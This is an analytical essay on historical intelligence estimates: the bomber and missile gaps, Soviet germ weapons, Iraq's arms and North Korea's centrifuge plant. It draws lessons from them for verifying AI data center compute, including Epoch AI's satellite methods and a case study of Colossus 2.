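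Many accounts of the bomber gap say that the Soviets tricked the attachés by flying the same aircraft past twice. Weapons and Warfare states this as fact, while Arms Control Wonk (2012) says the same ten bombers, of two types, passed six times. Kaplan says that intelligence analysts came up with the theory years later and that nobody has ever confirmed it. The trick would explain only a small part of the error. Even if all 28 bombers were different aircraft, the Air Force still extrapolated from 28 to as many as 800.

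Parade organizers also decide how many aircraft to show. CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) reported only 10 Bisons in that year's flypast. An analyst who again doubled the number on display would have concluded that the fleet had shrunk from 56 to 20 in under two years.

### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were genuine. Sputnik was an index, in Jervis's sense, because a country without powerful rockets cannot put anything into orbit. According to Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, President Eisenhower's staff secretary later recalled that the important thing about Sputnik was what they learned from it about Soviet missiles.

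But one successful rocket does not show how many more there are. On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". That June, Proctor and another CIA analyst, Roland Inlow, accepted in a paper that mass production had begun.

American radar in Turkey could follow the test flights, and a U-2 had photographed the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, two days after the first announcement. Neither source showed missiles ready for use anywhere else. Even so, in November 1957 the intelligence agencies predicted in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. Kaplan found no solid evidence behind the prediction. Air Force Intelligence had expected the Soviets to have 500 bombers,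 and when those failed to appear, it essentially applied the same number to ICBMs.

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the agency must be missing some. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile and stood to gain from a large Soviet program. In his experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for service, so a country about to field 100 of them must have carried out more than six. But the low count could also mean that the Soviets were not about to field 100 missiles, and over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly accepted this.

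The estimates then fell in stages. The table shows how many ICBMs or launchers the agencies expected the Soviets to have ready, with the Air Force's higher figures in separate columns. The last row comes from later CIA analysis.

| Date of estimate | 1961, joint or CIA figure | 1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, joint or CIA figure | Mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
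| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | | 91 | |

The agencies' joint February 1960 estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The Army and Navy came much closer, and by June 1961 they said the Soviets had only "a few". Few people at the CIA or the Air Force had taken their low figures seriously, partly because a small Soviet missile force would leave more of the American defense budget for the Army and Navy. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb, so the Navy may have been right about the missiles for a bad reason. British intelligence had much the same data but also made more accurate ICBM estimates than the Americans, which suggests that assumptions mattered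 more than data.

### Looking for missiles that were not there

By April 1960 an American working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and classed four others as possible. Inlow estimated that building a force of the projected size would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000, and the analysts had found no sign of such a workforce. The Air Force answered that the searchers were missing the evidence, since U-2s had not covered much of the country. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, so a failure to find missiles could hardly count against their theory. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2, and the flights over their territory ended.

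Corona, the first American spy satellite, replaced the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. Its first successful film capsule, in August 1960, held more usable photographs of the country than all 24 flights had produced, although the images were less sharp. According to Military Wiki, the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, searched Corona photographs themselves in January 1961 for large launchers and found none. That spring Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. Officials were slow to act on this because, according to Weapons and Warfare, his reliability was still uncertain and his material clashed with what they expected.

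In the summer of 1961, Corona photographs showed three ICBM complexes, all still under construction. In the September estimate that followed, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (published by the State Department, 1961), the intelligence agencies now believed the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, although they had good coverage of only "more than 50 percent" of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

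A rough calculation shows why photographing half the territory was enough to rule out a large force. The agencies thought a complex typically had eight launchers, so the 140 launchers at the low end of the old forecast would have needed about 18 complexes. If each had an even chance of lying in the half the Americans had not covered, the chance of missing all 18 was (1/2)¹⁸, or about 1 in 260,000. Two finished complexes, with 16 launchers, would have had a one in four chance of escaping notice, and the agencies' upper figure of 25 launchers allowed for a few such complexes. The calculation assumes that the Soviets had not deliberately placed their missiles outside the covered area, and that an analyst would recognize a complex in a photograph. The second assumption was reasonable, since the complexes had railway spurs and extensive support buildings.

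The agencies also worked out why there were so few missiles. The first Soviet ICBM flew well, but it was huge, its fuel could not stay in the rocket for long, and each launcher needed massive support facilities. Around 1958, Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller successor. Continued tests of the first missile had misled the analysts most, because they looked like preparations for deploying it.

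The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50 launchers. One of its reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". But a country that was bluffing would also behave aggressively, so this gave little reason to prefer an estimate of 50 launchers to one of 10.

Some of Khrushchev's boasts had substance. The same estimate credits the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) maintains that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It attributes the crisis to the impression Soviet rocket and space successes made on officials and the public. The CIA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the successes had also impressed its own analysts.

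### Exposure and the missiles in Cuba

The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicize the missile gap, reported the new, lower figures on 25 September 1961. On 21 October Gilpatric gave the government's version in a speech to business leaders in Virginia. He said the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in the attack. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

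A year later the Americans discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. Roger Hilsman, who then ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, later argued that Khrushchev needed a quick substitute for the ICBMs he lacked once he knew that the Americans had realized he was exaggerating his force. The September estimate fits his argument well. The agencies expected no substantial increase in Soviet ICBMs before late 1962, but the Soviets had plenty of missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, which could reach the United States from Cuba.

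Other historians give more weight to the reason Khrushchev emphasized in his memoirs, protecting Cuba from an American invasion. The United States had backed a failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Khrushchev may well have had both motives. The effect of Gilpatric's speech is harder to judge, because Khrushchev knew how few ICBMs he had long before it. The speech could have pushed him towards putting missiles in Cuba only if he had been counting on the bluff to make up for the shortage.

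### From a working prototype to a fleet

The bomber and missile gaps came from the same mistake. The Soviets had demonstrated a working weapon and had factories that could plausibly have built hundreds more. American analysts also saw a motive to build them and estimated a number, but the Soviets had not built them. German factories did produce aircraft in quantity, but observers mistakenly treated those aircraft as squadrons ready to fight.

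Evidence about finished weapons, such as tail numbers and launch sites, corrected the estimates of Soviet forces. It helped that the Soviets had not added the tail numbers to impress observers. Someone who sees one working cluster and a contract for a gigawatt of power is in much the same position as the analysts of 1957, and could make the same mistake by assuming that all the chips that power could run are already installed.

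### The bluffs that nobody exposed

These cases are well known because the bluffs were eventually exposed. Germany lost the war and its enemies read its files, and the Americans developed a satellite camera just as the missile dispute was at its worst. When a bluff is never exposed, the claimed force stays in the historical record as real. If governments had tried twenty such bluffs and observers had exposed five, historians would know only about those five and might conclude that bluffs rarely work.

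A bluff can also become true before anyone can check it. The Soviet Union built hundreds of ICBMs later in the 1960s. If Corona had started five years later, its photographs would have shown a large force, and there would have been little evidence except Penkovsky's word that Khrushchev had been bluffing in 1959.

The sample also lacks honest displays, because people rarely commission histories of estimates that turned out to be correct. An observer therefore can't use the German and Soviet cases to estimate how likely a given display is to be a bluff, which is the prior probability needed for the calculations in the previous section.

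## Hidden and ambiguous programs: Soviet germ weapons, Iraq and North Korea

While American analysts were overestimating Soviet bombers and missiles, they failed to recognize the Soviet germ weapons program. The Soviet Union had worked on these weapons since 1928, and it expanded the work enormously after signing a treaty that banned them. Iraq, by contrast, got rid of its forbidden weapons after 1991 but could not convince the United States that they were gone. Foreign analysts also failed to notice North Korea building a uranium plant inside a nuclear complex they were watching by satellite.

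### The island in the Aral Sea

In 1951 American intelligence had a report by Walter Hirsch, a former German intelligence officer, naming Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea as a Soviet testing ground for germ weapons. *The Enigma Of Soviet BW* (Lexow and Hoptman, 1965), a CIA article, describes the search that followed. Analysts studied the region's fishing, climate and geology but learned almost nothing about the island. Then high-altitude photographs from 1957 showed more than 150 buildings. The island had barracks for about 1,400 people, a walled compound that looked like laboratories, and five outlying sites, each with a tower.

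The layout looked military, but three things did not fit a germ-weapons range. The grids for measuring how an agent spreads were small and unlike those at American ranges. The site had no proper airstrip or equipment for decontaminating aircraft, and a neighboring island downwind had a settlement. New photographs in 1959 gave no further clues. Lexow and Hoptman concluded that there was no firm evidence of an offensive program, and that an advanced one should have been discovered by then, as Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons had been.

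The island was in fact the main Soviet open-air test site for germ weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that it became fully operational in 1936, closed during the war and reopened in the 1950s. The analysts had first suspected this, then doubted it, partly because they expected a Soviet range to look like an American one. They treated the lack of visible evidence as a sign that there was no such site, much as later analysts successfully argued against the missile gap. But a missile complex needed railway spurs and large support buildings, so their absence from photographs was evidence against one, while germ weapons need much less that would show in a photograph.

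### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but included no inspections. In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization that ran much of its new germ-weapons program. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* puts the whole program at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 people, roughly 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. The cover story was partly true, because many Biopreparat plants also made veterinary products and medicines for sale.

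The main equipment for producing bacterial weapons is a fermenter, a closed tank in which microbes grow. Drug companies, dairies and brewers use fermenters too. A building that contains them has few distinctive features on the outside, and Smithson writes that telling peaceful from military work "barely gets easier" on the inside. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, pointed out that research on how infectious a disease is, or how it behaves in the air, also serves both public health and weapons development. Countries without a weapons program are about as likely to have fermenters as countries with one, so seeing a fermenter should hardly change an observer's belief about whether a program exists.

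Many of the employees did not know what they were working on either. New scientists studied some property of a virus or bacterium and were told not to talk to neighboring laboratories. Those with the next level of clearance heard that the work was for defense against an American program. They learned that it was offensive only at the third level.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city closed to foreigners, and at least 68 people died. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, recount that a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October. American analysts needed such rumors to know where to look. When they then looked more carefully at satellite images from the spring, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city.

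Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American agencies gave their view in March 1980 in the *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, which appears as a State Department document. They thought the accident involved more of the agent than any peaceful purpose would need, and that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons program at the site. The State Department dissented on the second point. It accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence that the facility was currently producing them.

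Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA asked to review the evidence, was more skeptical and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. One point in favor of that explanation was that veterinarians had reported anthrax in animals before doctors reported it in people.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. They examined autopsy slides that showed signs of inhaled anthrax, interviewed people and mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

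This settled where the anthrax came from, but not what it was for. Meselson estimated that no more than a gram had escaped, an amount that a defensive research laboratory might have had. According to Wampler and Blanton, American weapons specialists "hooted" at the figure and insisted that the release must have involved pounds. Smithson puts the release at about 100 grams.

### What the defectors knew

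Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet germ-weapons scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Wright's obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), credits him with first alerting Western intelligence to the extent of the secret research. Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, followed in 1992. The West did not learn the full size of the program until these defections, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Soviet leadership still did not confess. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes internal documents in which senior officials debated the cover-up while rejecting American and British protests.

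The defectors' accounts also had to be checked. In *Biohazard*, Alibek claims that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax. The CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated production. But in 1995 an American team visited the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which had ten 20,000-liter fermenters and an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. This made his figures more plausible but did not confirm them, because a plant may produce less than its capacity.

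Alibek also said, and Smithson repeats, that the Soviet military decided in 1988 to put smallpox and plague on its SS-18 intercontinental missiles. However, according to the most detailed history of the program, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reviews, the Soviets never completed or tested such a system. Zilinskas, one of that history's two authors, notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to follow decisions at the top. Their accounts are therefore reliable about their laboratories' work, but much less so about Soviet war plans.

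### Iraq's missing proof

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles under United Nations inspection. Duelfer (2010), who had been deputy head of the inspectors, recalls that Iraq gave them minimal access from the start and turned over only the most obvious missiles and chemical weapons. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of the rest and kept few records, which left little evidence that the weapons were gone.

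Iraq hid a germ-weapons program for several years. Inspectors made progress by tracing supplies. Iraq had imported 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. It claimed the media were for hospitals, but its hospitals could have used only a small fraction of that amount. In 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents. That August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. He told inspectors about the weapons and said that Iraq had destroyed them. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials often cited what he said about the weapons but rarely mentioned his statement that they had been destroyed.

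The invaders found no militarily significant stocks. Duelfer later headed the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion. According to a passage from the group's 2004 report, quoted in Emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009), Iraq's capability was essentially destroyed in 1991, and Saddam wanted to recreate it once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran.

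Duelfer testified, as RFE/RL reported, that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous about whether Iraq had such weapons, mainly to deter Iran. Many of his own senior officers were unsure until late 2002. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* repeats one Iraqi general's phrase for the policy, "deterrence by doubt." This would be the reverse of feigned weakness, because a weak party benefits from looking as if it might be strong.

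But the group also found that Saddam wanted to end sanctions, a finding the British Iraq Inquiry reproduces. To do that, he had to convince inspectors that he had disarmed, and he could not convince them without also informing Iran. In late 2002 he readmitted inspectors, and Iraq submitted a declaration that it had no such weapons. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) calls this declaration the most accurate account of Iraq's weapons programs then available. Around the same time, American eavesdroppers heard an Iraqi officer order the removal of the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. The United States presented this as evidence of concealment, but an American military study of captured records later concluded that Iraq had been trying to comply.

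The two accounts may describe different periods. Saddam could have been content for years to leave Iran unsure whether he had weapons, and then tried to convince the Americans that he had none when they threatened to invade. Deliberate ambiguity is a weaker explanation for those last months, and it relies heavily on what Saddam and his subordinates said after they had lost. Iraq's long record of lying is enough to explain why people didn't believe a true declaration. The inspectors' failure to find anything didn't help much, because people who believed Iraq was good at hiding weapons expected them to find nothing.

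An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories, and the American government used his story in its case for war. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy about 60,000 tubes made of a high-strength aluminum alloy, and one shipment got no farther than Jordan. CIA analysts thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the type needed for bombs. Some centrifuges do have aluminum rotors, but specialists at the US Department of Energy objected that these tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick. The dimensions matched those of the tubes in an 81-millimeter artillery rocket Iraq already made.

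In October 2002 most of the American intelligence agencies nonetheless sided with the CIA. United Nations nuclear inspectors visited the rocket factory over the following months and came to agree with the Energy Department, as did the Iraq Survey Group after the invasion.

The strength of the alloy and the secrecy of the purchase had impressed the CIA, but a rocket maker under sanctions would also want a strong alloy and buy it in secret, so neither fact did much to separate the two explanations. The diameter and wall thickness did, and they pointed to rockets. The Carnegie Endowment's study of Iraq's weapons observes that intelligence agencies can assess capabilities more easily than intentions. The two are hard to separate when equipment is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses or fits several kinds of weapon. In this case, what the tubes made Iraq capable of depended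 on what it meant to do with them.

### The centrifuge hall at Yongbyon

On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials gave a tour of the Yongbyon nuclear complex to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and two colleagues. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes looking down from an observation deck at two long halls full of centrifuges. He had expected a "couple of dozen," according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010), but his hosts told him there were 2,000.

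The building was over 100 meters long and had a blue roof that satellites could see. Hecker had been inside it in February 2008, when it was a workshop for reactor fuel rods. The North Koreans had since rebuilt the interior for centrifuges, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Hinge Points* describes the plant as "built unnoticed by the world." Satellite images had already revealed a new reactor at the same complex because its builders had to dig a pit about 40 by 50 meters, whereas the centrifuges could be housed in an existing building.

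Hecker could see the casings of the machines, the pipes and a modern control room. For almost everything else he had to rely on his hosts. They said the plant was already enriching uranium, which he could not verify, and that they had made all the parts themselves. They gave its capacity as 8,000 separative work units a year (a measure of how much enrichment a plant can do). That figure is at least plausible. It comes to four units per machine, compared with about one for the older machines Iran was running, but the chief engineer said the rotors contained iron, which suggested a faster, steel design. Hecker couldn't inspect the rotors because they were inside the casings. He concluded that the plant was either working or would be soon.

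The plant could make about two tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year, which suited the reactor under construction, or up to 40 kilograms of bomb material if its operators rearranged the connections between machines. Hecker thought people or instruments on site could easily tell which it was making. He worried more about a second plant somewhere else, since nobody had detected this one even though the site was closely watched.

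In April 2009 North Korea had announced that it would build its own new reactor and make the fuel for it, including enriching the uranium. "No one believed us, including you, Dr. Hecker," his hosts told him. Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea's Mixed Messages* (2010) argues that North Korea put the plant at Yongbyon to show it off, and points to the complex's new guest house. If so, the display was a fairly good signal, because a country that couldn't build centrifuges would have struggled to fool an expert with 2,000 fakes, even on a hurried tour. The visit still established only a minimum for North Korea's enrichment capacity, because the hosts chose what Hecker saw.

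### Fermenters, centrifuges and data centers

A large AI data center is far easier to find than any of these facilities. Gas centrifuges typically use about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, so the machines at Yongbyon would have drawn about 46 kilowatts on average at their claimed capacity. A single rack of current Nvidia chips draws more than twice that. Even if North Korea's centrifuges were five times less efficient, they would have needed only about as much power as two racks. Putting a gigawatt of chips in an old workshop would require new power lines and cooling equipment that would be visible in satellite images.

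A data center's use is as ambiguous as a fermenter's. The same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations, and a visitor on a tour like Hecker's would see the same cabinets in each case. Chips are in one respect harder to monitor than centrifuges, because the operators of a centrifuge plant have to physically rearrange it to make bomb material efficiently, whereas a data center's operators can switch to another job in software. An inspector who checked what the chips were doing one day would therefore learn little about what they did the next.

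Chip purchases can mislead analysts as the aluminum tubes did. A government that orders thousands of advanced chips may want them for a secret military model or for its universities. Analysts would have to look for details that suit one use much better than another, as the Energy Department did. One such detail might be very fast connections between thousands of chips, which a large training run needs more than a service answering many separate customers does. But developers like to use the same cluster for both, so this clue is weaker than the rocket's diameter was in the case of the tubes.

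A state with many chips would find it as hard to prove it had hidden none as Iraq found it to prove it had no banned weapons. Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents and its records are off by 2% because of breakages, resales and poor bookkeeping. That leaves 20,000 unexplained, even if nobody has hidden any. At Colossus 2's power use per H100-equivalent, they would need only about 17 megawatts of IT power, which an ordinary commercial data center could supply. In 90 days at 40% utilization, they could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A rival would have to decide whether the gap was an error or a secret project, and satellite images of the state's large data centers would not help.

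People who work at a site may be able to say what its chips are doing, as the leaked memo about xAI's utilization shows. But a large secret AI project wouldn't necessarily leak, even if many people knew about it. The Soviet germ weapons program had about 65,000 people, and no senior member defected for 17 years after the treaty. The KGB watched them constantly, and few of them knew more than their own part of the work. An American company couldn't count on its engineers to stay quiet, because they can leave for a competitor, but a government that kept its engineers in a closed city might be able to.

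## Measuring data centers from satellite images, permits and filings

Epoch AI keeps a public directory of large AI data centers, with an estimate of the power and chips at each. It publishes its method, so anyone can repeat the calculation or dispute it.

### Finding a site

Epoch AI's researchers usually start from a news story, a company announcement or a local document, then look at satellite images of the area it points to. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found new buildings on a large patch of cleared land. The buildings matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

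From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. To tell them apart, Epoch looks for cooling equipment with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building, and a substation, which connects the site to the grid. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. These signs vary by country. Substations usually stand in the open in the United States but are often inside a building in China.

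Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels ten meters wide, which is enough detail to show when land was cleared and a roof was built. To count fans, Epoch AI needs pixels of about 30 centimeters. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation, and Epoch's whole record of Colossus 2 uses five such images. Because new images and documents arrive irregularly, Epoch treats each date in its records as the earliest at which it expects a site to have reached a given size.

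Permits can fill some of the gaps. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air permit, and the application lists the number and size of its generators. It may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Developers often install enough backup generators to run the whole site at its peak, in which case their total capacity is a fair estimate of the site's. But the largest AI data centers increasingly have less backup than that, so this method would underestimate their capacity. A permit also describes what the developer planned when it applied, which may differ from what it builds.

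### From fans to chips

To estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, Epoch uses two formulas:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment has to remove along with the heat from the servers. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, which is 1.2 or 1.4 by default, as in the first section. Epoch estimates the capacity of a cooling unit with a statistical model that it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The model's inputs are the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans.

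The next steps lead from power to computing capacity:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and other parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers equipment outside the servers.

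Epoch often has to guess the type of chip from what the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened, according to Epoch's separate data on chip ownership. For example, it assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025. This guess is probably the weakest step, because a site filled with older or less efficient chips would look the same from above.

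Chip makers' specifications and product names can also make an estimate wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia normally advertises a peak speed that applies only when software can skip part of the arithmetic, so Epoch halves it. "GB200" can mean a single processor or a module that contains two.

### How accurate the estimates are

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's rule of thumb is that three gallons a minute equal one cooling-tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat. The permit therefore implies a capacity of 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

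Epoch's estimates of cooling capacity are uncertain because the same unit can provide up to twice as much cooling as the model predicts, or as little as half, depending on how its owner runs it. Epoch has found only two sites with a known cooling capacity, and its estimates for both were nearly exact. For sites with less direct reference data, such as a chip count, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted it after seeing larger errors on the same data. Epoch more cautiously expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between about 360 and 700 MW.

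Several kinds of evidence about one site can narrow the range of estimates for its power. Epoch has six for the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI. Some are direct reports of the site's power, and others are estimates from the cooling equipment or the chips. The resulting figures for each building's facility power are between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. The six are not fully independent, because the same developer planned the power supply and the cooling for the same load. But misjudging a chiller doesn't lead a researcher to misjudge a turbine, so the agreement protects against errors in reading the images.

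Epoch made one such error at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, and they remove much more of it for their size, so Epoch calculated 1.5 GW for the building. The researchers knew something was wrong because that figure was unrealistic for a building that size. If the error had been only 50%, they might not have noticed.

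Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, since analysts can hardly determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from them. The Federation recounts this objection and replies that images can still verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. Both points seem right. An image taken before the roof goes on can also reveal something about the interior, because the foundations may show where the rows of racks will stand.

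### What the directory misses

Epoch estimates that its directory covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity. The margin of error is wide, partly because nobody knows the world total, so Epoch estimates it from chip sales. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, although Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to balance this. The directory leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. Sites under 100 MW are easy to miss and could add up to a lot of compute.

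China is harder to cover because Epoch relies heavily on permits and company disclosures to find sites and learn their owners' plans, and what authorities publish online varies greatly between countries. Coverage is therefore likely to be poor in the countries where a government could most easily hide a data center. The Federation recommends satellite monitoring particularly for less transparent countries such as China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but warns that analysts may not be able to find data centers from images alone unless they already know where to look.

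Even in the United States, Epoch's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard building, which has no visible fans. Epoch may also analyze a site perfectly and still not know who uses it, because AI developers and cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

### Colossus 2 in January 2026

In January 2026, Musk announced his gigawatt cluster and said it would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Epoch AI replied that it could see only about 350 MW of cooling. It has since published a dated record of the site, which combines satellite and drone images with the company's later disclosures. The table gives the record's main entries.

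| Date | What Epoch saw | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers, which could support about 200 MW; gas turbines not fully connected | not given | not given |
| 19 October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 13 January 2026 | One array of large air coolers almost complete, two more under construction | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, second about half complete | 490 MW | 556,000 |
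| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The entry for 13 January describes the site four days before Musk's post. Epoch's reply gave a figure of 350 MW, which is more favorable to Musk than the 239 MW in its later record. The earlier figure is probably higher because xAI had already installed some of the cooling for its next batch of chips.

Musk's gigawatt claim could be true only of the site's design, because in January the site fell short of a gigawatt by any measure of power. At a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.4, its 239 MW of IT power corresponds to about 335 MW of facility power. Adding the older Colossus 1 site, which Epoch AI puts at 340 MW of IT power, brings the combined facility power to about 810 MW.

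The 239 MW figure comes from SpaceX's S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public. The S-1 lists 210 MW of "compute power" and 110,000 GB200s for the first cluster there. Epoch takes the 210 MW to mean the power of the servers, and multiplying it by 1.14 gives 239 MW. The two numbers in the S-1 also show that SpaceX was counting individual processors rather than two-processor modules. At 1,833 watts per processor, 110,000 processors need about 202 MW, while 110,000 modules would need about 403 MW.

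The filing also made it possible to check the estimates based on cooling equipment. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* had already inferred the same number of chips from the chillers. Epoch's own count in September implied about 200 MW, 16% below the eventual 239 MW, but an error of that size doesn't matter when the disputed claim is a gigawatt.

The figure for June is less certain than the one for January. In its filing, SpaceX described a next phase of at least 220,000 GB300 processors and over 400 MW. With the first two clusters, the total is about 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW of IT power. Epoch judged that SpaceX had completed this phase by mid-June, because the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power supply about 900 MW. Both are somewhat below 946 MW, but well within the margin of error. The site could therefore run roughly the number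 of chips SpaceX described, but that number still comes from SpaceX.

Colossus 2's power supply can be observed separately from its coolers, because its electricity comes from gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects and data centers, estimated from satellite images that 59 turbines there could generate about 1.3 GW in mid-May 2026. The site had no power from the local utility at the time. A researcher could have caught a mistake about the coolers in Tennessee by checking the turbines' capacity.

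Musk's claim was premature. The site's facility power passed a gigawatt between early April and mid-June, three to five months after his post, and its IT power was still slightly below a gigawatt in June. The January image suggests the claim was premature rather than invented, since it shows two more arrays of coolers under construction. His other forecast was further off, as Epoch expects the site to reach 1.5 GW of IT power in February 2027, ten months after the April date he gave.

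### Why a filing carries more weight than a post

An S-1 is a registration statement under the Securities Act of 1933. If it contains a false statement that matters to investors, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. Several parties therefore have a financial reason to check whether the building really holds 110,000 chips. Investors who sue over a social media post generally have to show that its author knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In January 2026, xAI was also still a private company.

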